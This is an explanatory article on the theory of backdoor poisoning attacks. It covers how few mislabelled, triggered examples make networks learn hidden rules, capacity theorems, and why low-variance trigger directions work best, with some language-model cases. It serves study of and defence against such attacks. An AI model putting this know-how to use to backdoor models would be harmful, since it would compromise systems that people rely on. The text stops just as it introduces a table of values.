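# When Overparameterised Neural Networks Learn Poisoned Training Examples

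## What it means for a network to learn a poisoned example

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a few training examples so that the trained model follows a hidden rule, called the backdoor. The model gives any input containing a certain pattern, called the trigger, the label the attacker chose, and it labels all other inputs as usual. The attack does not always work. The same 50 poisoned examples can do far more harm to one model than to another, and much of the theory of backdoor poisoning concerns why.

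The attack dates from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) poisoned the training data of networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs, with a dishonest contractor who ran the whole training as the attacker. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can succeed with access to the data alone. After about 50 poisoned images were added to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, the network identified more than 90% of faces with the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen.

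Most earlier poisoning attacks aimed to reduce a model's overall accuracy. They worked mainly on simple models such as linear classifiers because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) explain in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, an expressive model can memorise the outliers and stay accurate on clean data. Other attacks target a few particular test inputs. Backdoor poisoning is more ambitious, as *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out, because it affects any test input that carries the trigger. Not every backdoor comes from poisoned data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in certain models by tampering only with the random numbers used to set them up.

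### Fifty images in ten thousand

Suppose a training set holds 10,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 1,000 of each digit. An attacker picks 50 images, none of them a seven, paints a three-by-three-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "7". *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used the same kind of patch and relabelling, at much higher poisoning rates of 5% to 20%.

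The poison count here is 50 and the poison fraction is 0.5%. The distinction matters because in the 161 training runs of *SilentCall* (2026), on a language model, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the count rather than the fraction. Papers also calculate the fraction differently. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers, divides by the size of the whole training set. Turner and colleagues divide by the size of one class, so their 6% is 0.6% of the whole set.

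Trigger strength is the length of the vector that the trigger adds to an input. An image can be represented as a list of pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in their clean digit images, so the patch raises nine pixels from 0 to 1 and has a strength of √9 = 3. On photographs, the same patch would add a different vector to each image, depending on the pixels it covered.

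The network trained on these images contains many hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. The most common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative values with zero, so its output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w the weights and b the constant. A unit is active on an input if its output is above zero and silent if it is zero. Width is the number of units in a hidden layer, depth is the number of layers, and output dimension is the number of outputs. Here there are ten outputs, one per digit, and the largest gives the label.

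The digit network in *BadNets* had two convolutional layers, whose units each take input from a small window of the image, followed by a layer of 512 units and a layer of ten outputs. It had roughly 280,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is 28 for every image in the example. A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

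Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. Trainers often add ridge regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This keeps the weights smaller, which makes it harder for the model to fit a few odd examples.

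Early in training, the 50 altered images have a strong effect on the network's weights. Once the network has begun to recognise digits, its predictions for these images are far from their false labels, and all 50 images push it towards the same answer. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, measured both effects on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a trigger blended into the whole picture. Gradients from poisoned images were larger than those from clean images and pointed in more similar directions. But when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, there were too few to dominate training.

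Networks therefore tend to learn poisoned images early. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks. Small patches like the one in the digit example are an exception. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss fell more slowly on images with such a patch than on clean images, although the backdoor worked well in the end. This is probably because augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images, which can cut off or alter a small patch.

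After training, the network is tested in two ways on images it was not trained on. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images patched with the trigger that it gives the attacker's label. Turner and colleagues rightly leave out images whose true class is the target, since labelling a patched seven as a seven is no evidence that the attack worked. With 2,000 test images, 200 of each digit, that leaves 1,800 to patch. If the network labels 1,620 of them as sevens, the attack success rate is 90%. If it labels 1,940 of the 2,000 unpatched images correctly, clean accuracy is 97%.

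The success rate also needs a baseline, because a network trained without the poison still mistakes some digits for sevens. Only the excess over that rate is due to the attack.

### Four events

"The network learned the poison" can mean any of four things:

- Fitting: after training, the network gives the 50 altered images the label 7.
- Activity: some hidden unit has an output above zero on the altered images.
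- Selectivity: some hidden unit is active on the altered images and silent on clean ones.
- A working trigger: fresh images with the patch come out as sevens.

Being active on patched images is a weak condition. A unit that responds to vertical strokes is active on patched and clean fours alike, so its activity doesn't indicate a backdoor. But if every unit in a hidden layer output zero on every patched image, the layers above would receive the same zeros each time, and no information about the patch could reach the output.

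Fitting is a stronger condition, but it does not give the attacker a working trigger. A network could use one hidden unit for each of the 50 altered images, with weights that copy the image. If all the images have the same length as vectors, the unit's constant can be negative enough that no other image activates it. When active, the unit adds a large amount to the output for "7", so the network fits all 50 poisoned images. Each unit is also selective for the image it copies, since no clean image activates it. Yet a fresh image with the patch activates none of the 50 units and gets its ordinary label, because the network has memorised the poisoned images without learning a rule about the patch.

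*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formally defines the attacker's goal with two separate conditions. First, some classifier of the permitted kind must make no errors on the combined clean and poisoned training examples. This condition leads to the paper's measure of spare capacity, called memorisation capacity. Second, the trained classifier must give the target label to at least a specified share of new triggered inputs from the other class.

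A network can train on many images containing a trigger without reliably learning to associate the trigger with the target class. Turner and colleagues added a trigger to CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels unchanged. Even with 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With false labels, 75 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for a very successful attack.

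A network can classify a correctly labelled image of a bird from the bird itself, so the patch adds little. When the label is false, the bird no longer predicts it, and the network has to use either details unique to each image or the patch that all the poisoned images share. Adjusting for the patch once can replace many separate adjustments for individual images. This is a reason to expect the network to rely on the patch, though not a proof that it will.

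### A backdoor with no selective unit

A backdoor can work without a detector, meaning a single unit that is active when the patch is present and inactive otherwise. A very small network shows this.

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. On clean inputs x₂ is always zero, while x₁ lies between 1 and 2 for the positive class and between −2 and −1 for the negative class. The trigger sets x₂ to 3. The network has two ReLU units, A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and outputs "positive" when A − B is above zero. On clean inputs A − B equals x₁, so the network classifies them all correctly. On a triggered positive input A is zero and B is between 1 and 2, so the network outputs "negative". Clean accuracy and attack success rate are both 100%.

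But B does not specifically detect the trigger, because it is equally active on ordinary negative inputs. A triggered input with x₁ = 1.5 and a clean one with x₁ = −1.5 produce the same pair of unit outputs, 0 and 1.5, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the hidden layer.

Since A − B equals x₁ − x₂, this network is equivalent to a linear classifier, and Manoj and Blum proved a general result for that case. If the clean data leave some directions of the input space unused, the attacker can add a vector along one of them. Given enough poisoned examples, any training method that reaches zero training error then produces a working backdoor with high probability, even though a linear classifier has no hidden units.

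Trained networks often contain something close to a detector for the trigger. In the digit networks of Gu and colleagues, some filters in the first layer (small sets of weights that the layer applies at every position) appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was present. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean with 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images and found units that responded far more strongly to the triggered ones. A network trained on clean data showed no such gap. However, a stronger response does not show that a unit is selective for the trigger, because the unit may also respond to clean images. The comparison also covered only units that the experimenters had already identified as responsible for the backdoor.

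Evidence against the detector picture is harder to get, partly because some studies measure units one at a time. *PBP* (2024) defines a "backdoor neuron" by the sensitivity of each individual unit, and notes that this ignores the joint effects of several units. *BackdoorBench* scores each layer by its most selective unit, using the share of poisoned images among those that produce the unit's highest outputs. In VGG19, an older design without shortcut connections, the score was sometimes very low, even near the output. Low scores went together with low attack success rates, so most of these cases are probably weak backdoors rather than backdoors without a detector.

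Language models offer better evidence. One unit in such a model may serve several distinct concepts, so researchers now often study directions in a layer's activity, called features, instead of single units (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review). In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues examined the 60 features that contributed most to a backdoor in the model Gemma-2-9B. With falsely labelled poison, 27 to 35 of the 60, depending on the trigger, were active mainly on triggered text. With correctly labelled poison, only 10 to 16 were, and the model also used 23 to 26 of the 60 on clean text.

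### Fixed and trained hidden layers

A hidden unit can become selective during training only if training changes its weights. In a random-feature model, the hidden weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights, so any selective unit was selective by chance from the start.

A random-feature model is a simple case of a kernel model. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similarly the model represents two inputs. In this case, K is found by multiplying each hidden unit's outputs on the two inputs and averaging the products over all hidden units. After training with a ridge penalty, the model's output on a new input x is a weighted sum of K(xᵢ, x) over the training examples xᵢ. A poisoned example therefore adds to the output on a new image containing the trigger only through units that are active on both.

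A network with trainable hidden layers can undergo lazy training, in which it acts like a kernel model whose kernel is fixed at the start. This happens when the network is very wide and its initial weights are a suitable size. Each weight then has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the hidden units keep responding to nearly the same features. In feature learning, by contrast, gradient descent turns the hidden weights towards directions that lower the loss, and the trigger may be one of these.

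Seddik and Seddik (2026) compared a lazy network with a feature learner in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, at the same dose as the digit example. They drew 10,000 artificial points in two classes and poisoned 1% of one class, or about 50 points. A linear classifier stood in for the lazy network, and the feature learner had one extra unit with a quadratic response. Both were right on 93% of clean points, so about 7% of triggered points would have received the attacker's label without any poison. At trigger strength 1, the attack success rate was 8% in both models, so the poison had almost no effect. At strength 5, it was 33% for the linear classifier and 70% for the feature learner.

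Neither model is flexible enough to fit all its training labels, so a trigger can work on most fresh inputs even when the model fails to fit some poisoned examples. The comparison favours the feature learner in one respect, because Seddik and Seddik set the direction of the extra unit to the one most sensitive to the trigger instead of training it. In a separate test with ten times the poison fraction, they let gradient descent find the direction, and it reached between 64% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

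## Whether the model can represent both the clean rule and the poison

A model can learn a backdoor only if some setting of its parameters assigns the attacker's label to triggered inputs and still classifies clean inputs correctly. Manoj and Blum based a theory of two-class problems on this requirement. They proved that an attack exists if the model has a certain kind of spare capacity, and that no fully successful attack exists if it has none. The theory works well for linear classifiers but explains much less about large neural networks, because they nearly always have this capacity.

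### The formal problem

Inputs come from a probability distribution D, and a true classifier h* gives each input its correct label, +1 or −1. The learner chooses from a set H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum assume that H contains h* and that neither class is very rare. The learner picks a classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training set, a method called empirical risk minimisation. If several tie, it may pick any of them.

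A patch function takes an input and returns it with the trigger added. It must not change the true label, so h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for clean inputs x. For example, a four with a white square in the corner is still a four. If h* is a linear classifier, it labels x by the sign of w·x, so a trigger at right angles to w never changes the true label. A trigger shorter than the margin, which is the smallest distance between a clean input and the boundary where the label changes, never changes it either.

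The attacker knows D, h* and the allowed patch functions. The attacker chooses a target label t and a patch function, then draws m inputs of the other class, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in H fits all the training data, clean and poisoned, and the classifier the learner chooses has an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold however many clean examples the learner has.

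### Memorisation capacity and the two theorems

A classifier can differ from h* on inputs that never occur in clean data without losing any clean accuracy. Memorisation capacity measures how much freedom this gives. Take k non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, no two of which overlap. There are 2ᵏ ways to assign one label to each set. The sets count as memorisable on top of h* if, for every one of these assignments, H contains a classifier that

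- gives every input in each set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. For backdoors, the only sets that matter are those produced by the allowed patch functions. Each function produces one set, which contains the patched versions of all inputs outside the target class.

An older measure, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, it is d. Memorisation capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, because taking one point from each of the k sets gives k points that H can label in every possible way. Memorisation capacity can be much lower, because the classifier must also classify clean data correctly.

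Manoj and Blum's main positive result is that an attack exists whenever the capacity on the relevant sets is at least 1. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof has two steps. First, because the capacity is at least 1, H contains a classifier that labels clean data correctly and assigns t to every patched input, so the lowest possible training error is zero. The learner might pick a different classifier with zero training error. Second, if there are enough poisoned examples relative to the VC dimension, then with high probability every classifier in H that fits them all also assigns t to nearly all new patched inputs. The second step uses uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for all classifiers in H at once.

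With a capacity of k, the attacker can run k attacks at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The poison count for each trigger rises slowly with k, which enters only through log(k/δ). At δ = 0.05, going from one trigger to 100 raises that term from 3.0 to 7.6.

If the capacity on the relevant sets is zero, no attack can succeed. Suppose an attack does succeed. Patched inputs then never occur in clean data, because otherwise a classifier that labels them t would be wrong on a fixed share of that data, and its clean accuracy could not come close to 100%. So H contains a classifier that is right on clean data and labels the patched set t. The true classifier h* gives the same set the other label. H can therefore label the set both ways, which means the capacity is at least 1 and contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

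This impossibility result covers only attacks that can get as close to perfect as the attacker likes on both clean and triggered inputs. It does not rule out a trigger that works some of the time and slightly lowers clean accuracy, so the theory does not cover the partly successful attack on Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier.

### Linear classifiers with and without room

Manoj and Blum show that if inputs have d coordinates but clean data occupy only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. In a two-class version of the digit task with 784 pixels per image, the capacity would be at least 100 if 100 pixels were black in every clean image.

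The proof constructs the backdoored classifier directly. Let v be a vector of length 1 at right angles to all clean inputs, and let the trigger add ηv to an input, where η is the trigger strength. Take the classifier

sign(w*·x + c·t·(v·x)),

where w* holds the correct weights and c is a positive number. On clean inputs v·x is zero, so the labels stay correct. On triggered inputs v·x equals η, and the second term is ctη. If cη is larger than any value that w*·x takes on clean data, the second term decides the label, which is therefore t. There are d − s such vectors at right angles to one another, and the attacker can choose the label for each independently.

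Here the VC dimension is d, so on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples are enough. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,900 images, up to a constant factor. Attackers often need far fewer in practice, because the bound has to cover even the zero-error classifier that is least helpful to the attacker. Most usefully, the bound does not depend on the number of clean examples. The same 7,900 images would be enough among ten million clean ones, so the poison fraction can be arbitrarily small.

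The attacker does not need to know which directions the clean data leave unused, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the data if d is large enough. In the original paper, d had to be on the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowered this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 20, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the requirement falls from about 480 dimensions to about 92, ignoring constant factors.

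The capacity of the same set of classifiers drops to zero if the clean data instead fill a solid region, such as a ball around the origin. Any linear classifier other than h* disagrees with h* on the wedge between their boundaries. Some clean data fall in that wedge, so the other classifier misclassifies them.

More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum's example uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and classifiers whose label may switch a limited number of times. If the true rule switches once and H allows seven switches, the capacity is at least three, because changing the label of a single point takes two switches and a single point has probability zero. But an attacker could exploit this only with a patch function that sends every input to one of a few isolated points. Such a patch replaces the input, so it has little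 in common with a sticker that only marks a picture.

The learner can also restrict H so that no model in it fits both the clean rule and the poison. Suppose it requires a score w·x of at least 1 for every positive example and at most −1 for every negative one, and limits the length of w to 1/γ, where γ is the best margin on clean data. If the target label is positive, a trigger has to raise some inputs from −1 or below to 1 or above, so it must add at least 2 to the score. A trigger of strength η adds at most η times the length of w, so w needs a length of at least 2/η. If η is no greater than γ, that is at least twice the limit. With enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the training set, and this failure is a warning that the data may be poisoned. The calculation also shows that weaker triggers need larger weights, which memorisation capacity does not reflect.

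### How large a network must be to fit arbitrary labels

Most of the theory for neural networks concerns the simpler question of how large a network must be to fit every possible labeling of N training points. Papers on this question often call the answer "memorization capacity" too, but it differs from Manoj and Blum's quantity because it puts no condition on the network's outputs for other inputs.

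The early results are for networks with one hidden layer. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) describes Baum's 1988 result that N/d hidden units, rounded up, are enough to fit two-class labels for N points if the points have d coordinates and lie in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. Baum's units output 1 when their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Later work showed that four times as many ReLU units can fit arbitrary real-valued labels. For 10,000 points in 784 dimensions, that is 13 of Baum's units or 52 ReLU units. Each unit has 784 weights, so both networks still have more than N parameters.

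Deeper networks need fewer parameters to fit the same number of points. Vardi and colleagues proved that about √N parameters are enough to fit N points separated by a minimum distance, using a network with 12 units per layer and about √N layers. With at most L layers, about N/L parameters are enough. For 10,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 parameters with 10 layers or 100 parameters with 100 layers. No other design can do much better, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most on the order of P².

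The network in this proof works as a lookup table. Its first layers turn each input into a single number, scaled so that any two training inputs are at least 2 apart and therefore have different whole-number parts. The construction divides the inputs into about √N groups. For each group, one very long number holds the binary digits of all the inputs and another holds the digits of their labels. Later layers read these digits one stored input at a time, compare each with the current input and output the matching label.

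A network that memorises N examples with about √N weights needs about √N bits of precision in each weight, and Vardi and colleagues proved that some such increase in precision is unavoidable. For 10,000 examples with two-class labels, 100 weights of 100 bits each hold 10,000 bits, one for each label. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the number of parameters has to grow almost in proportion to N, however deep the network is.

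Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, worked out how width and depth can trade off. Their networks of width W and depth L satisfy

W²L² log W ≤ constant × N(log(1/δ) + log C),

where C is the number of classes and δ now stands for the smallest distance between two inputs in a ball of radius 1. Leaving log W aside, a network with twice the depth can have half the width. Since the number of parameters is roughly W²L, it can also have half the parameters. Yang and Yang proved lower bounds that match this up to logarithmic factors when the inputs are not extremely close together. If they are extremely close, or if the labels can be any real numbers, the network needs about N parameters and depth no longer helps.

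The number of classes has little effect in this formula, since going from ten classes to 1,000 raises log C only from 2.3 to 6.9. But Yang and Yang's network outputs the label as a single number, so the result does not cover an ordinary classifier with one output per class. Trigger strength also has little effect in the formula. If a poisoned image and its clean original are both in the training set, the distance between them is the trigger strength, and a trigger ten times weaker adds only 2.3 to log(1/δ).

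These bounds have to hold for the worst possible labels, but real data are usually easier. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) gives a bound for two classes that depends on how the data are arranged. The proof covers each class with balls centred on its own examples, and each ball can extend almost to the other class. The size of the network depends on the number and shape of these clusters, so a hundred images in one cluster need not require a larger network than a single image. A weak trigger can require a larger network, because the poisoned images lie close to clean ones with another label and the balls have to be small.

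Dirksen and colleagues study networks that give an image and its shifted copies the same label. These networks have zero capacity for a backdoor triggered by shifting the whole image sideways, so they cannot learn it however large the network is.

These results all concern what a network can represent, but two experiments measured what trained networks fit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random labels. The amount they stored grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.78 bits per parameter. A label for one of ten digits carries 3.3 bits, so 50 arbitrary labels would take about 210 parameters at that rate. The digit network described earlier is a different kind of network, but it has 280,000 parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

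Attri and Guth (*Memorization in image classification*, 2026) trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The width needed to fit N images grew roughly as N to the power 0.4, so 16 times as many images required about three times the width. The exponent is close to the 0.5 that Yang and Yang's formula gives at a fixed depth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Why capacity does not predict which poisons work

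In the digit example, one extra hidden unit can add a backdoor to a network that already classifies clean digits correctly. The unit sums the nine pixels under the patch. On clean images these pixels are black, so the unit outputs zero and no prediction changes. On a patched image it outputs 9, and a large enough weight from this unit to the output for "7" makes the network predict "7" whatever the other pixels show. In a deeper network, one more unit per layer can carry the value forward. Any network with one spare unit in each hidden layer can therefore represent the backdoor, and an overparameterised network normally has far more.

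A single dark grey pixel in the same corner would work equally well in this construction, with a larger weight. Capacity therefore does not explain why networks learn some triggers easily and others hardly at all. It also does not explain why Turner and colleagues' attack worked far better with false labels, since the network has to represent the same rule however the attacker labels the poison.

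Even when a solution exists, gradient descent may not find it. Attri and Guth also trained a network on images replaced with random pixels. It memorised the data when the batch size (the number of images per update) and the learning rate stayed fixed. When both grew with the dataset, the same network, with the same capacity, failed to memorise a quarter or more of the dataset within 100 passes. In 2021, it was an open question whether standard training could find the very compact networks of Vardi and colleagues.

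The most serious difficulty is in the proof that an attack exists. An overparameterised network can fit any two-class labelling of its 10,000 training images, so its VC dimension is at least 10,000. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constant factor, the formula requires at least 100,000 poisoned images, ten times the whole training set. This gives no reason to expect 50 to be enough. Manoj and Blum acknowledge, in a footnote to their discussion of detecting backdoors, that uniform convergence and VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalise, but their attack theorem relies on the same kind of argument.

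Without uniform convergence, a perfect fit to the poisoned examples does not guarantee how the network will treat new inputs containing the trigger. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more with one another even as they grew more confident. Poisoned images differ from randomly labelled ones because they share a trigger, which gives the network a common rule to learn. However, an overparameterised network can represent both that rule and a separate memory of each poisoned image, and its capacity gives no reason to expect training to produce the rule rather than the memories.

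## How the trigger's direction compares with the clean data

A model can learn a backdoor with little harm to its predictions on clean inputs when those inputs hardly vary in the direction of the trigger. To respond to a trigger, the model has to give weight to its direction, and that weight also changes the scores of clean inputs. The more clean inputs vary in that direction, the more good predictions these changes spoil, so training keeps the weight small when the variation is large and lets it grow when there is very little.

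### Variation in a direction

Let v be a vector of length 1 in the trigger's direction. The number v·x measures how far an input x lies in that direction. Its variance across clean inputs is its average squared distance from its mean, and its standard deviation s is the square root of the variance. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so the variance is large when v represents overall brightness and small when v represents a fine checkerboard pattern.

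The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance in any direction v as vᵀΣv. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much pixels i and j vary together. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that Σv = s²v. The eigenvalue s² is the variance in that direction, so the data vary least along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

Suppose a linear classifier gives clean inputs scores near +1 or −1, according to their class. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to some negative examples, which make up a fraction φ of the training set, and relabels them +1. Their scores are now about 2 too low. If training adds a weight b in direction v, it raises these scores by αb. It also shifts the score of each clean input by b times v·x, which adds about s²b² to the average squared error. The best b minimises

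s²b² + φ(2 − αb)²

and closes the following share of the gap:

φα² / (s² + φα²).

In the digit example, the dose φ is 0.005 and the strength α is 3, so φα² is 0.045. Training would close 4% of the gap if s were 1 and 82% if s were 0.1. In the digit images the corner is always dark, so s is zero and nothing in the clean data opposes the weight. This is why a single poisoned example can sometimes be enough.

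Seddik and Seddik's exact solution for a linear classifier contains the same share in the limit of few poisoned examples and strong triggers. The trigger strength an attacker needs is therefore proportional to s/√φ, so along a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation, the attacker needs a trigger a tenth as strong.

Their formula uses 1/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) in place of the plain variance vᵀΣv. The two are equal when v is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise, 1/(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is smaller, because it measures only the variation in v·x that the rest of the input cannot predict. The brightness of a corner patch varies widely between photographs, but the surrounding pixels predict much of it. A linear classifier can subtract that prediction, so a patch can behave like a low-variance trigger even when its plain variance is large.

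### Overlap between triggered and clean inputs

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, bounding a model's errors by how far triggered inputs overlap with clean ones. Their attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, adds the trigger and sets the label to 0, whatever the true class. The learner estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1.

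Let R be the learner's average error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned inputs. Let q be the share of clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from their class mean, measured in the trigger's direction. (If the classes differ, q is the larger share.) When the error is the absolute difference between two probabilities, the bounds are

error on clean inputs ≤ (R + cq) / (1 − ρ)

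error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + cq) / ρ

where c is a constant. They hold if the trigger is at least four times as long as the distance between the class means in its direction.

Variance affects the result through q. For Gaussian data and a trigger of length 4, q is the share of inputs more than 1 away from their class mean. This share is 32% when s is 1, 4.6% when s is 0.5 and 0.006% when s is 0.25. Wang and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that if clean inputs of the other class are common where triggered inputs land, the error on triggered inputs cannot fall to zero, however much data the learner has.

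For Gaussian data and a fixed poison fraction, the best trigger of a given length lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The length needed for success grows in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, because errors on both clean and triggered inputs must shrink as fast as those of a model trained on clean data. Going from 10,000 examples to a million raises √(ln n) by only 22%. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds.

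In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues trained on 100 points in two dimensions and poisoned 20% of them. The class means were 6 apart horizontally, and the variance was 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Of the five trigger directions they tried, the vertical one gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. The vertical direction was also perpendicular to the line between the class means, so this test cannot separate the effect of low variance from the effect of being perpendicular to that line.

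The trigger's overlap with the difference between the classes matters in its own right. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024), a two-layer network learns both the trigger and the clean features if the trigger's inner product with those features is small enough. At a poison fraction of 0.5%, the limit on the inner product is 0.005, ignoring constants, when the trigger and the features all have length 1. The limit rises to about 0.4 when the trigger has length 3.

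*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, by Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), proposes more generally that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data should barely change the model's predictions on the original data, provided the two sets are far apart. The idea comes from kernel models, in which a poisoned example with almost no similarity to a clean input contributes almost nothing to the prediction for that input. The paper's experiments with deep networks and standard image datasets also supported the hypothesis.

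The hypothesis better explains why clean accuracy survives than why the trigger works. For the trigger to work, new triggered inputs must resemble the poisoned examples as well as lie far from the clean data. A single strange image can be far from all clean data without affecting what the model does with other images. Distance also matters only relative to the variation in the data, s. A shift of 3 separates two groups completely if s is 0.1 and hardly at all if s is 10.

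### Very small poison fractions

The error bound for triggered inputs has ρ in the denominator, so it is nearly useless when the attacker poisons very few examples. With 50 poisoned examples in 10,000, 1/ρ is 200. The error R is an average over a mixture that is 99.5% clean, and in the worst case all of the error falls on the triggered inputs. If R is 1%, the bound is at least 2. No error can exceed 1, so the bound would also hold for a model that had ignored the poison altogether.

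More clean data can make the bound worse. If the number of poisoned examples stays at 50, ρ is 50/n and R/ρ is nR/50. For methods such as nearest neighbours, R typically shrinks like n to the power −2/(p + 2), where p is the number of input dimensions. This is always slower than 1/n, so nR/50 grows. With two dimensions, going from 10,000 examples to a million cuts R tenfold but raises nR/50 tenfold.

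Such attacks can still succeed. Manoj and Blum's guarantee for linear classifiers does not depend on the poison fraction, and the language model in *SilentCall* learned its backdoor according to the number of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the fraction shrinks towards zero, but they expect the answer to depend on the clean data and the learning method. With nearest neighbours, for instance, 50 poisoned examples in a distant cluster would win a vote among the 15 examples nearest to a triggered input, but they could not make up half of the nearest 201.

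### An exact model with many dimensions

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, derived formulas for what a classifier learns, rather than bounds on its errors. In their model, clean inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, and both classes have covariance matrix Σ. The attacker picks examples from the negative class that make up a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds the trigger αv to each and changes its label to +1. Training chooses the weights w that minimise the average loss plus a ridge penalty of strength λ.

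The number of dimensions p grows in proportion to the number of examples n, so p/n approaches a fixed ratio and the weights always contain some random error. Classical statistics usually holds p fixed while n grows, so that error shrinks to zero. A linear classifier is overparameterised when p/n is above 1. The curves that Flynn and colleagues calculated kept the same shape at ratios of 1.05 and 1.10.

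The model also assumes that the trigger is almost at right angles to the class means, even after the covariance matrix has stretched them. This assumption is realistic for most triggers. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a small colour photograph.

In this model, the attacker chooses the trigger's strength in training but not at test time. A sticker on a road sign can only be so large, but a trigger in a training image has no such limit. Flynn and colleagues therefore vary the training strength α and hold the test strength fixed. They find that the attack success rate peaks at a finite α, while clean accuracy rises with α. They also find that the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least.

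### Why the success rate peaks

The alignment w·v determines how far a test trigger moves the score. For the squared loss, its average approaches

Aα / (B + Cα²)

as the dimension and the number of examples grow, where

- A = φG(1 + 2(1 − φ)M)
- B = 1 + M
- C = φG(1 + (1 − φ)M).

G depends on the trigger's direction, and M depends on how well the class means separate the classes. In the paper's notation, G is τg_vv and M is τg_μμ, where τ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when examples far outnumber dimensions. If the trigger's direction v is an eigenvector with variance s², then G = 1/(s² + λ/τ), so G is larger when the variance is lower.

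The alignment rises at first because the numerator grows with α, then falls because the denominator grows with α². Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at α² = B/C. If G and M are both 1, then

α² = 2 / (φ(2 − φ)).

The peak is at a strength of about 4.5 when the poison fraction is 0.05, and about 10 when it is 0.01. The peak strength is roughly 1/√(φG), so an attacker with a fifth as many poisoned examples needs a little over twice the strength to reach the peak.

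The decline occurs because a strong trigger is easy to fit. The larger α is, the smaller the weight needed to raise the scores of poisoned examples by the required amount. A test trigger of fixed strength is multiplied by this smaller weight, so it moves the score less. The following values come from the formulas with G = M = 1 and a poison fraction of 0.05. A positive score means that the average triggered input gets the attacker's label.

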